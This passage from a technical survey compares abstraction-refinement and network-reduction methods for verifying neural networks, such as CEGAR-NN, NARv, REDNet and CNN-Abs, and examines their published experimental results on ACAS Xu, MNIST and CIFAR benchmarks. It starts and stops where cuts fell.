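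| Merging and freezing (NARv) | UNSAT, for one region | ReLU network with one output | the same |
| Interval weights | UNSAT | intervals as weights and biases | a mixed-integer solver with an adapted encoding |
| Interval biases | UNSAT, for one region | intervals as biases only | Marabou, with extra inequalities or inputs |
| Clustering (DeepAbstract) | nothing, unless the error bound covers the whole region | ReLU network with the original outputs | all six can read it, but the published widening rule is for DeepPoly |
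| Removing stable neurons (REDNet) | UNSAT and SAT, for one region | ReLU network with the original outputs | all six |

The first two constructions need a single output and a known direction, so the reduced network cannot be reused for another property, which Chau and colleagues regard as a drawback. A robustness query about a digit therefore needs either extra neurons that combine the nine comparisons or nine separate reductions.

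DeepPoly and IBP can prove a property on a merged network, and the proof holds for the original. If they fail, they return "unknown" without a counterexample. The property may be false, the merging may have been too coarse, or the verifier's own bounds may be too loose, and refinement helps only if the merging was too coarse. Without a counterexample, the refinement loop also lacks the information it uses to choose which neuron to split off. It could rank neurons by weight differences alone, or use an arbitrary input from the region, but it could no longer show that the property is false. Even after undoing every merge, it might end with "unknown" on a network larger than the original.

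The rewriting step alone can weaken an incomplete verifier. Suppose h = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, q₁ = ReLU(h), q₂ = ReLU(h) and y = q₁ − q₂. DeepPoly computes a lower bound of 0 for h, so it treats q₁ and q₂ as exact copies of h and obtains y = 0. But q₁ is inc and q₂ is dec, so both Elboher and colleagues' method and NARv split h into a separate copy for each. The output is now the difference between two separate neurons with equal values, as in the running example, and DeepPoly returns [−1, 1]. The two networks compute the same function, but DeepPoly can prove y ≤ 0.25 only for the original.

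Neurify can continue the loop whenever it finds a counterexample, but it often times out before finding one. The loop's termination proof guarantees a definite answer for every ReLU network if the back end is Reluplex, Planet or Marabou and has enough time.

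## Experiments with Marabou and Planet on abstract networks

An UNSAT answer on an over-approximation also holds for the original network, but reaching it can take longer than verifying the original directly. Several teams have compared the two approaches by running the same verifier on the same query twice, once on the original network and once in a loop that merges neurons and refines the merged network where necessary. A difference in the results therefore comes from the abstraction.

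These experiments do not show how combining abstraction with a verifier compares with using other verifiers. Nearly all use versions of Marabou older than 2.0, and the networks are few and mostly small. Each team also tested its own method and chose the queries and time limits.

### More ACAS Xu properties solved, on larger networks

Elboher and colleagues combined their four-class merging method with Marabou, and later papers call the combination CEGAR-NN. They first compared two ways of building the starting network. Abstraction to saturation merges as many neurons as the rules allow. Indicator-guided abstraction picks some inputs in advance and stops merging as soon as one of them violates the property on the merged network. Saturation was almost always faster, although the indicator-guided networks stay closer to the original and should need fewer refinements. Saturation may have been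 faster because Marabou solves very coarse queries quickly, even if it has to solve more of them.

The main comparison used saturation on 90 queries (two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks), with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou alone solved 35 queries, and Marabou with abstraction solved 58. On the queries that both solved, abstraction reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds (17.7 hours) to 1,045 seconds (about 17 minutes).

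The counts of solved queries are better evidence than the median runtimes. The medians cover only queries that both versions solved, so they leave out those that Marabou could solve only with abstraction. Elboher and colleagues do not state how many queries both versions solved, and the number could be anywhere from 3 to 35 given the totals. On half of these queries, Marabou without abstraction needed at least 17.7 hours, which is close to the time limit. A shorter or longer limit would therefore have changed which queries both versions solved, and probably the median too.

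The loop reached its answers on abstract networks with an average of 385 nodes, compared with 310 in the originals, so the speed-up did not come from a smaller network. The abstract networks can be larger than the originals because merging starts from the rewritten network, which has up to 1,200 hidden neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the abstract networks were easier to verify because many original neurons were still merged. The number of unstable neurons may also have fallen, but they did not report it.

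### Fewer robustness queries solved, with a lower median time

The results were different for local robustness. Elboher and colleagues looked for inputs on which the best advisory scored much lower than the second-best (the lowest score wins). They then tested whether changing each input value by at most δ = 0.1 could make the second-best advisory win. Using 20 inputs for each network gave 900 queries, again with a limit of 20 hours.

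Marabou solved 893 of the queries without abstraction and 805 with it. But on the 805 queries solved both ways, abstraction reduced the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

Both results can be true because they describe different queries. Without abstraction, Marabou solved all 805 queries that it solved with abstraction, plus another 88. The median describes only the middle of the 805, so the 88 failures don't affect it. A time of 0.026 seconds suggests that the loop usually ended with its first, fully merged network. Merging exaggerates the output, but the query can still be solved on the merged network if the gap between the two best advisories is wide enough. If the gap is too narrow, the loop has to refine the network, possibly until it is larger than the original, and it would have been better to run Marabou on the original from the start.

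The failures probably used more time in total than the successes saved. If the average saving were 15 seconds, like the median, the 805 successes would have saved about 3.4 hours, while the 88 failures used 1,760 hours. The average saving may well be higher than the median, but it would have to be about 2.2 hours per query to offset the failures. The reported times also appear to cover only Marabou's work on the queries, not the merging, which could matter when a query takes 0.026 seconds.

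A user could get much of the benefit by trying the fully merged network for a few seconds and then switching to the original. Elboher and colleagues did not test this.

### Marabou and Planet on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested NARv, their tool for merging and freezing neurons, with both Marabou and Planet on one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and one CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100. Each query tested local robustness to changes of up to δ per pixel. The largest values of δ were close to the point where the networks stop being robust, which makes the queries hard.

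Each δ had 25 MNIST queries and 12 CIFAR-10 queries, with a limit of 10 hours (36,000 seconds) per query. Each table cell gives the number of queries solved and the average time in seconds.

| Network and δ | Marabou alone | Marabou with NARv | Planet alone | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25; 60 | 25; 100 | 25; 366 | 25; 119 |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22; 7,085 | 25; 972 | 25; 1,182 | 25; 260 |
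| MNIST, 0.04 | 15; 17,063 | 25; 2,458 | 25; 1,143 | 25; 454 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7; 28,465 | 20; 8,057 | 25; 1,276 | 25; 586 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12; 8,824 | 12; 1,582 | 1; 34,642 | 8; 12,682 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4; 28,516 | 8; 12,545 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 19,097 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,242 | 0; 36,000 | 3; 15,250 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,201 | 0; 36,000 | 3; 21,187 |

These averages count each timeout as 36,000 seconds, so failures raise them. That makes them a fairer measure than medians over jointly solved queries.

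The abstraction helps Marabou more on harder queries. For the largest change to the MNIST images, it raised the number of queries solved from 7 to 20. For the smallest, Marabou alone solved every query in about a minute, and the abstraction made it 65% slower. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not help on very easy problems. On CIFAR-10, Marabou solved 34 of 48 queries with the abstraction, up from 16 without it.

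Planet solved every MNIST query without abstraction, so abstraction could only save time, and it cut the average solving time by 54% to 78%. On CIFAR-10, abstraction increased the number of queries Planet solved from 1 to 21 of 48.

The last two entries for Planet with NARv contain an error. If nine of twelve queries timed out, the average would be at least 27,000 seconds, but the reported averages are 15,250 and 21,187. Either the times or the numbers solved must be wrong, so the total of 21 is uncertain. The improvement is not in doubt, because the rows for δ = 0.001 and 0.002 are consistent and show a rise from 1 to 15 queries solved.

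As with the ACAS Xu robustness queries, the loop tended to succeed quickly or not at all. At δ = 0.003 on CIFAR-10, Marabou with NARv timed out on five queries, which account for 15,000 of the average 15,242 seconds, so the seven solved queries must have averaged about seven minutes each.

Switching verifiers sometimes helped more than abstracting the network. For MNIST at δ = 0.05, Planet alone solved all 25 queries in an average of 21 minutes, while Marabou with abstraction solved 20 and averaged more than two hours. But on CIFAR-10, Marabou alone solved 16 queries and Planet alone solved one. The experiments used only one network per dataset, so they cannot show which kinds of network suit which combination of verifier and abstraction.

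### Reusing the search after a refinement

CEGAR-NN verifies each refined network from scratch, even though each differs only slightly from the one before. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a way to keep part of the earlier search, implemented in a tool called AR⁴.

Suppose the verifier has shown that the merged network has no violation when a merged inc neuron v is active (raising the value of an inc neuron raises the output). Refinement then splits v into v₁ and v₂. The weights into v are the larger of the weights into v₁ and v₂, so if v₁ and v₂ are both active, v is active too. The refined network's output is also never higher than the merged network's. A violation with v₁ and v₂ both active would therefore have been a violation of the merged network with v active, which the verifier has already ruled out. So once it sets v₁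 to active, it can set v₂ to inactive. A mirrored rule applies to dec neurons.

The shortcut is valid only if the verifier has made the same phase choices in both searches for v's layer and all earlier layers. In every later layer, it must have fixed all inc neurons as active and all dec neurons as inactive. The method also requires modifying the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN can call any suitable verifier as it is.

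The tests covered 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of two hours each.

| | CEGAR-NN | AR⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts on 900 robustness queries | 116 | 95 |
| Timeouts on 180 safety queries | 9 | 7 |
| Queries solved faster than by the other tool | 119 | 188 |
| Queries that only this tool solved | 5 | 28 |
| Average number of search states | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The gain is modest. The number of search states fell by 21.5%, but the searches were already so short that there was little to reuse. Keeping track of earlier results took 82 of the 885 seconds of an average run. Elboher and colleagues compared AR⁴ only with CEGAR-NN, so the test does not show whether either tool was faster than Marabou alone.

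Zhao, Zhang and colleagues speed up the loop differently in *CLEVEREST*. They look for counterexamples with adversarial attacks, which are fast heuristic searches for inputs that a network gets wrong, and call the verifier less often. They report a significant gain in efficiency on ACAS Xu.

### Raising the limit on the output

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) tries to compensate for the higher output of a merged network by raising c, the property's limit on the output. Its tool, CEGARETTE, uses bound propagation to find a lower bound l on the merged network's output and an upper bound u on the original's. If l is higher than u, merging has raised the output by at least d = l − u everywhere in the region. Proving that the merged network's output stays at or below c + d then proves that the original's stays at or below c.

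In their example, the original network is

y = 3 ReLU(10x) + 4 ReLU(x),

x lies between 20 and 21, and the property is y ≤ 800. Merging gives y = 7 ReLU(10x). The original's output is at most 714, but the merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every input is a spurious counterexample. Here d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, and the new limit is 1,486. The merged network stays below it, and the answer is UNSAT.

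In this example, however, the bound of 714 already proves the property, because 714 is less than 800. In general, if u is at most c, the bound on the original network already proves the property and the merged network is unnecessary. If u is greater than c, the new limit c + l − u is lower than l, so every input in the region violates it on the merged network. As published, the rule can therefore produce a new UNSAT answer only for properties that bound propagation on the original network has already proved.

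With a two-hour limit, CEGARETTE finished 851 of the ACAS Xu robustness queries and CEGAR-NN finished 397. CEGARETTE's result depended heavily on how it computed bounds. It finished 833 queries with DeepPoly, 851 with a faster symbolic method, and 397 with IBP, the same number as CEGAR-NN. The improvement is probably due to the many queries that good bounds on the original network can settle without any abstraction.

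Cohen and colleagues also tested three MNIST networks with 144 to 320 hidden neurons, with a three-day limit per query. Across the three networks, CEGARETTE finished 1,823 queries and CEGAR-NN finished 1,221. On the deepest network, which has 15 hidden layers, CEGARETTE finished fewer (529 against 595). Cohen and colleagues attribute such differences to the sensitivity of the search to small changes in its input. They did not run Marabou alone because they considered it established that abstraction often improves on direct verification. In the 2019 experiment, however, direct verification solved more of the ACAS Xu robustness queries than abstraction did.

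### Conflicting reports on the size of the abstract networks

In the 2019 experiment, the final abstract networks for the solved robustness queries averaged 104.4 nodes, about a third of the original 310. Liu and colleagues ran the same method on ACAS Xu robustness queries and found averages of 684 to 887 hidden neurons, two to three times the original 300. The table gives their results for 900 queries at each δ, with a one-hour limit. Each cell shows the number of queries solved and the average number of hidden neurons in their final networks.

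| δ | CEGAR-NN, saturation | CEGAR-NN, indicator-guided | NARv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884; 828 | 892; 860 | 888; 271 |
| 0.02 | 731; 824 | 815; 882 | 881; 210 |
| 0.03 | 368; 784 | 497; 887 | 893; 212 |
| 0.04 | 233; 684 | 327; 884 | 886; 229 |

The size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference. The 2019 experiment used δ = 0.1, and a proof for that region also covers every smaller region around the same input. The merging rule does not depend on the region, so the loop starts from the same fully merged network for every δ. If that network was enough to prove robustness at δ = 0.1, it is also enough at δ = 0.01. With the same inputs and program, the smaller perturbations should have led to at least as many quick proofs on very small networks.

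The time limits do not explain the difference either. A 20-hour limit gives the loop more time to finish on large, heavily refined networks, which would raise the 2019 average rather than lower it. The 2019 figure also counts inputs and outputs, but these add at most ten nodes.

Liu and colleagues explain that CEGAR-NN starts by quadrupling the network, which is how an abstract network can have more than 300 hidden neurons. But the 2019 experiment used the same step, so this does not explain why its abstract networks were so much smaller.

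The queries may have differed. Elboher and colleagues chose inputs with a wide gap between the two best advisories and checked only the second-best. Liu and colleagues describe their property as an unchanged classification, which would involve all four other advisories. They say they used the same ACAS Xu benchmark, but do not describe how they selected the inputs. Narrower gaps or more competing advisories would lead to more spurious counterexamples and therefore larger networks.

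Differences in the program or its settings are another possible explanation, and two later runs of CEGAR-NN give this some support. It solved 784 of 900 robustness queries within two hours in the residual reasoning tests, but finished 397 in Cohen and colleagues' tests, also within two hours and on the same model of processor. Cohen and colleagues describe their queries as 20 previously proposed properties and cite the 2019 study for them. The results differ even though the two papers share three authors. Cohen and colleagues' paper also gives different numbers of MNIST queries in the text (653, 797 and 560) and in the results (664, 946 and 696).

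Averages over solved queries are a poor measure of network size. In Liu and colleagues' test with saturation, the average fell from 828 to 684 as δ grew, while the number of solved queries fell from 884 to 233. The queries that needed the most refinement probably timed out, so the average excluded them. An average can also combine two very different groups. A fully merged ACAS Xu network has at most 30 nodes, counting its inputs and output, and a fully refined one has about 1,200. If 94% of queries ended on the smallest network and 6% on the largest, the average would be about 100 nodes, close to the 2019 figure.

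Both reports may be accurate for their own queries, but neither gives a typical network size for the method. Even within the 2019 study, the average was 104 nodes for robustness and 385 for the two ACAS Xu properties. NARv's networks were consistently smaller than the original, but only by 10% to 30%. Its advantage over CEGAR-NN is clear at δ = 0.03 and 0.04, where it solved almost all the queries and CEGAR-NN solved between a quarter and just over half. But Liu and colleagues did not include Marabou alone in this comparison, and in 2019 Marabou alone had solved 893 of 900 robustness queries.

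### Cutting convolutional networks

Merging suits fully connected layers, but for convolutional networks, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) remove connections instead in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their tool, CNN-Abs, picks a convolutional or max-pooling layer deep in the network and computes an interval for each of its neurons. It then cuts the connections into that layer and treats the neurons as new inputs that can take any value in their intervals. It also removes earlier neurons that no longer affect the output.

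The abstract network over-approximates the original because its new inputs can take every combination of values that the original neurons could, and many others. If Marabou returns a spurious counterexample, CNN-Abs reconnects some of the neurons. This works well for convolutional layers because each neuron depends on only a small part of the previous layer, so reconnecting a few neurons restores only part of the network. In a fully connected layer, a single neuron can depend on the entire previous layer.

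Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. They used 100 images and three perturbation sizes per network, 900 queries in total, with a one-hour time limit, and checked only the second-most likely digit. CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone. On queries that both solved, it took 84.3% of Marabou's time on average, and its median time was 75.4% of Marabou's. Neither tool solved the remaining 325 queries.

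The benefit came almost entirely from UNSAT queries. CNN-Abs solved 61 UNSAT queries on which Marabou alone timed out, usually using only a small part of the network. On SAT queries the two were about equally fast, and CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before it found a real counterexample.

Ostrovsky and colleagues also compared five rules for choosing which neurons to restore first, along with a random order. The choice made little difference, which suggests that the quality of the first abstraction matters more than careful refinement. CNN-Abs also uses tighter bounds for max-pooling layers, and these may account for part of the improvement.

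### Newer work

Research on merging has continued. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bases its abstraction on the similarity between neurons. Elboher and colleagues (2025) propose producing certificates on abstract networks, also using a refinement loop. To save time, they would run the verifier without certificates until it returned UNSAT and only then produce one. They expect smaller networks to lead to smaller certificates.

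Many of the leading complete verifiers simplify the activation functions instead of the network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies the idea of CEGAR to this kind of simplification. When the simplified functions allow a spurious counterexample, the method identifies the neurons whose approximation errors contributed to it and splits those first.

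## Experiments with bound-propagating verifiers on reduced networks

Abstraction helped Marabou and Planet most when it shortened a long search. IBP and DeepPoly do not search, so reducing the network saves less time. They also cannot recover lost precision, so if merging makes the bounds slightly too loose, they return "unknown" instead of a proof.

If a reduction halves the width of every hidden layer, the number of weights between hidden layers falls to a quarter, so IBP handles that part of the network at most about four times as fast. DeepPoly's time grows with the cube of the layer width, according to Zhong and colleagues, so it could run up to eight times as fast. For an exact solver, each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so removing ten of them can cut the worst-case number of cases by a factor of 1,024. Building the reduced network also takes time, and a few extra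 seconds matter more when the verifier itself needs only seconds.

### DeepPoly on clustered networks

Ashok and colleagues tested DeepAbstract, which merges neurons with similar activations, on MNIST networks with DeepPoly as the verifier. On a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. The table gives the results for six reduced versions. A proof on a reduced network also applies to the original if it still holds after the published rule widens the bounds to allow for the merging error.

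| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5, 6 | Reduction | Proofs carried back | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

At a reduction of 14.7%, the whole process took 25% less time than DeepPoly on the original network. Clustering took 13 seconds and carrying the proofs back took 5. If running time were cubic in layer size and every layer had shrunk by 14.7%, the saving would have been 38%, but two hidden layers and the 784-pixel input layer kept their full size. A user could run DeepPoly on the original network for the five images left without a proof, at about 14 seconds each, and still finish the whole set in about 37 minutes.

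With slightly more merging, almost all the proofs fail. The failures come from the rule's error term ε, the distance between a neuron and its representative, rather than from the reduced network itself, because DeepPoly still proved the smallest version robust for 196 images.

To remove more neurons, DeepAbstract has to group neurons that are less alike, so ε grows. Ashok and colleagues also make ε larger by taking the Euclidean distance over all the sample inputs together. If two neurons differ by 0.01 on each of 1,000 samples, ε is about 0.32.

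The widening rule then multiplies this error by the weights of each later layer. Because the rule works with separate intervals, errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. If each layer enlarges an error fivefold, an error that enters three layers before the output is 125 times as large when it reaches the output. Merging in early layers is therefore the most damaging. Removing 10 more neurons from layer 3 reduced the number of proofs by five, while removing 25 more from layer 4 did not reduce it. Removing another 50 from layer 4 reduced it by 127.

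The proofs fail almost together because ε depends on the sample inputs and not on the image under test, so the rule widens the scores of all 200 images by similar amounts. A proof holds only if the correct digit's lower limit stays above the upper limits of the other digits, so most proofs fail once the widening exceeds the typical gap. Even the 195 successes are not strict proofs about the original network, because the theorem behind the rule has gaps.

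Ashok and colleagues also reduced a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons by 61.7%, which lowered its test accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the reduced one, plus 214 seconds for the clustering. In this test, they used the reduced network as a replacement for the original and did not transfer any proofs back. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether proofs would transfer. The network with layers of 300 neurons lost 0.2 points of accuracy when reduced by 39.9%, but at about half that reduction none of its proofs transferred any more.

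Better merging might allow larger reductions for the same error. LiNNA, Chau and colleagues' weighted-combination method, can use either activations or weights, and in their tests activation-based methods generally did better.

### Interval weights and interval propagation

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal encoded their interval-weight networks as mixed-integer programs instead of running IBP on them, and used Gurobi to compute the output range of an ACAS Xu network. They tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 abstract nodes, with 30 random groupings for each number. Gurobi returned no answer for the original network. On the reduced networks it took most of the total running time, and the running time rose sharply beyond a certain number of nodes.

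The upper limit on the output fell steeply over the first few increases in network size. With 2 nodes, this limit varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons the random grouping had merged. The lower limit was always 0, which is not very informative because the paper's definition applies ReLU to the output layer as well. Gurobi never finished on the original network, so the experiment cannot show how much wider these ranges are than the true one.

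Boudardara and colleagues' INNAbstract also uses interval weights and can shrink an ACAS Xu network to 10 neurons in total. According to Ladner and Althoff, the resulting output ranges have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, too wide to verify the network's specifications. They do not say which verifier computed the ranges, so we cannot tell from this result whether Boudardara and colleagues used IBP.

Manino and colleagues came closer to testing interval arithmetic on reduced networks. They evaluated several abstractions at 10,000 points around a chosen input and recorded the largest overestimate. Each input was a single point, so the intervals came only from the merging. Interval weights and Elboher and colleagues' four-class merging gave overestimates several orders of magnitude larger than those from GINNACER, Manino and colleagues' own method. The abstract networks also took longer to run, on average,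 than the originals.

| Network | Original | GINNACER | Interval weights | Four-class merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 10.9 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 4.8 | 20.7 | 66.6 | 29.4 |
| Machine-sound autoencoder | 5.5 | 26.9 | 58.5 | 31.0 |
| Detector of people in photographs | 12.5 | 13.7 | 246 | 1,270 |

These times are noisy, and Manino and colleagues did not optimize their code for this measurement. But IBP on an original network takes about as long as two normal runs, which is shorter than nearly all the times for the abstract networks.

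None of these experiments compares IBP on an original network with IBP on its reduced version over the same input region. The construction with interval biases replaces neurons with their ranges, which IBP does anyway, so if IBP supplies those ranges, it finds exactly the same output bounds on both networks. The reduction would also save little time, because computing the ranges takes most of an IBP run on the original network.

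### REDNet with α,β-CROWN, PRIMA and VeriNet

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet, which removes stable neurons without changing the network's output on the input region. They used 12 image classifiers and 359 robustness queries, leaving out properties known to be false. The reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average and 95 times smaller in the best case. Finding and removing the stable neurons took 0.14 to 3.5 seconds per query.

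Each verifier ran on both the original and reduced networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the international verification competition in 2021 and 2022, combines linear bounds with a search that splits unstable neurons. It runs on a graphics processor. PRIMA is ERAN's multi-neuron method. The table gives the average number of ReLUs after reduction and the speed-up for each tool. A dash means PRIMA crashed or timed out on every query for the original network.

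| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Reduction ratio | α,β-CROWN speed-up | PRIMA speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 1,536 | 992 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet4b | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.9 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResnetA | 11,364 | 4,655 | 2.4 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResnetB | 11,364 | 4,426 | 2.6 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 2,211 | 2.6 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
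| CIFAR-10, 8_255Simp | 16,634 | 2,168 | 7.7 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 6,495 | 9.6 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, SkipNet | 71,650 | 7,019 | 10.2 | 1.73 | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideKW | 6,244 | 567 | 11.0 | 1.14 | 5.27 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,064 | 3,251 | 14.8 | 1.66 | 4.69 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 55,460 | 2,395 | 23.2 | 2.46 | – |
| CIFAR-100, large | 286,820 | 7,207 | 39.8 | 2.52 | – |

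Larger reductions generally gave α,β-CROWN larger speed-ups, but the speed-ups grew much more slowly than the reductions. The average speed-up was 1.52. One reason is that removing only stable neurons reduces the computation in each search step but leaves the number of possible cases unchanged. The rewritten convolutional layers can also take longer to compute, and the changed structure can lead α,β-CROWN to split neurons in a different order.

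The largest speed-up, a factor of 2.52, may be overstated. α,β-CROWN took an average of 14.29 seconds on the large CIFAR-100 network and 5.68 seconds on the reduced version. Zhong and colleagues do not state whether the 5.68 seconds include the 3.5 seconds that the reduction took. If that time was left out, adding it lowers the speed-up to about 1.6.

PRIMA's average speed-up of 1.99 over nine networks depends heavily on two of them, and the median is 1.20. PRIMA relies on DeepPoly, whose cubic complexity explains why PRIMA can gain more than α,β-CROWN from the same reduction. On the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network, PRIMA was slower after the reduction but proved 14 properties instead of 5. PRIMA rules out the wrong classes one at a time and stops at the first one it cannot exclude. On the reduced network, it excluded classes that had previously stopped it, so it checked more classes and took longer.

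On the reduced networks, α,β-CROWN proved 346 properties within its 300-second limit, up from 335 on the originals. PRIMA proved 98, up from 61, and 22 of the additional 37 were on the three networks where it had previously crashed or always timed out. VeriNet, another complete verifier based on bounds, ran 1.65 times as fast on average and proved 102 properties, up from 81. Of its 21 additional proofs, 18 were on two networks that it could not read in their original form. Much of the gain for PRIMA and VeriNet thus came from REDNet's simple output format and from queries that had been too slow to finish, rather than from tighter bounds.

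### When a reduced network gives tighter or looser bounds

A reduction can tighten bounds by combining formulas that the verifier would otherwise handle separately. In Zhong and colleagues' small example network, the always-active neurons contribute −a + b to one output, where a = x₁ + x₂ + 3, b = 2x₁ + 4, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. On the original network, IBP bounds a by [1, 5] and b by [2, 6] at best, so it bounds −a + b by [−3, 5]. REDNet first combines the formulas into x₁ − x₂ + 1, and IBP then finds the exact range, [−1, 3]. DeepPoly finds this range on the original network too, because it keeps exact formulas for stable neurons, so REDNet saves it time but doesn't improve this bound.

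Merging neurons that are only similar usually widens the computed bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three hidden neurons that range over [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7]. Their weights into the first output are 2, 1 and 1, so IBP gives that output the range [15, 22]. If the three neurons share the range [3, 7], the first output's range grows to [12, 28], and the second's grows from [46, 55] to [31, 59]. The second output is still always larger than the first, so the proof succeeds on both networks.

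If one more input can vary, the merged ranges become [4, 28] and [17, 59]. These overlap, so the proof fails on the reduced network, although it succeeds on the original. Merging only the two similar neurons gives [8, 22] and [37, 55], which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds again. All the weights in this example are positive. Bassan and colleagues point out that this simplified merging is not sound in general, and they use the interval-bias construction in their experiments.

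That construction doesn't loosen IBP's bounds, but it can make bounds much looser for methods that track how neurons depend on one another, because it discards those dependences. In the running example, DeepZ bounds y = h₁ − h₂ by [−0.5, 0.5]. If the reduction replaces both neurons with their range [0, 1], the bounds widen to [−1, 1].

### Zonotopes on automatically reduced networks

Ladner and Althoff tested their interval-bias reduction with CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that, like DeepZ, uses zonotopes. Large zonotopes are slow to compute, so the method shrinks each layer before passing a zonotope through it. To do this, it passes simple intervals one layer ahead to find neurons with similar ranges, then removes these neurons.

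Verification time fell roughly in line with the size of the network. On an ACAS Xu property, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and verification took 4.21 seconds instead of 7.38, including the time spent on reduction. CORA split the input region into pieces and used the same reduced network for all of them, because it was valid for the whole region. On a convolutional MNIST network, the average time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Neighbouring pixels often have similar brightness, so the method could also merge inputs here, leaving an average of 28 out of 784.

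The precision lost through reduction depends on the tolerance, which sets how wide a range of values the neurons in a group may cover. The table shows the trade-off for two MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.005. The proof rates are relative to what CORA proved on the original network.

| Tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: proofs kept | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: proofs kept |
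|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 55.7% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |

In the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes many more neurons but loses some proofs. In the ReLU network, it removes almost no additional neurons, because most of the neurons that the method merges are inactive over the whole region and would disappear at any tolerance. Raising the ReLU network's tolerance to 0.1 loses 24% of the proofs and can even leave a larger network. For pixel changes of up to 0.002, the network kept 36.0% of its neurons at a tolerance of 0.1 and 34.8% at 0.001. Aggressive merging in early layers widens the ranges in later layers, so fewer neurons there are similar enough to merge.

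These losses are gradual, unlike the collapse in DeepAbstract's results. Ladner and Althoff compute the error from ranges for the specific image, while DeepAbstract applies the same ε to every image. Their method also doesn't require the user to choose a tolerance. It starts with a very small network and keeps more neurons each time the proof fails, up to the original network.

Ladner and Althoff also applied the reduction to a simulated quadrotor controlled by a neural network. The verifier has to bound the network's output again at every time step, so reusing one reduced network for many steps is useful. After four seconds of flight, they enlarged the set of possible states by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for that enlarged set. CORA could use the reduced network in 60% of the remaining steps and used the original in the others. The final bounds on the quadrotor's altitude were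 insignificantly wider.

### Provable explanations

Bassan and colleagues use the same reduction to explain an image classifier's decisions. Each explanation is a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees that no small change to the other pixels can alter the predicted class. Small sets are more informative, since the set of all pixels always qualifies. The standard way to find a small set starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time, with a verification query for each, so a 28 × 28 image needs up to 784 queries.

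With abstraction, the program answers these queries in a refinement loop. It starts on a network with 10% of the original neurons and adds another 10% after each spurious counterexample. If a counterexample is genuine, the pixel has to stay. The table compares the average time per image with and without abstraction, over 100 images from each dataset. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

| Dataset | Original network only | With abstraction | Time saved |
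|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

Reduction suits this task because the queries vary in difficulty. At first nearly all pixels are fixed, so the input region is small and a coarse network is enough. As the program releases more pixels, the region grows and the program needs larger networks. Bassan and colleagues found that the program settled most pixels on the smaller networks.

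Starting with a small network and refining it worked better than using any single network size. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the program left an average of 204 pixels in the explanation when it refined the network, and 409 when it used only the original network. Fixed networks with 50% and 90% of the neurons left 285 and 373 pixels. A fixed network with 10% left 507, more than the original, because its loose bounds made many queries fail.

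Bassan and colleagues also prove that the final set is minimal, so no single pixel in it could be released. This guarantee assumes that the verifier can settle every query on the full network. If a bounding tool returns "unknown" for one of these queries, a pixel may stay in the explanation only because the bounds were too loose. The set would then be larger than necessary, but fixing its pixels would still guarantee the prediction.

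## Experiments in which a retrained smaller network replaces the original

A proof about a retrained smaller network is useful only if that network is deployed instead of the original. The main drawback is then any accuracy lost by making the network smaller.

### How R4V shrinks and retrains a network

R4V, the tool that Shriver and colleagues built, changes a network's architecture with three operations:

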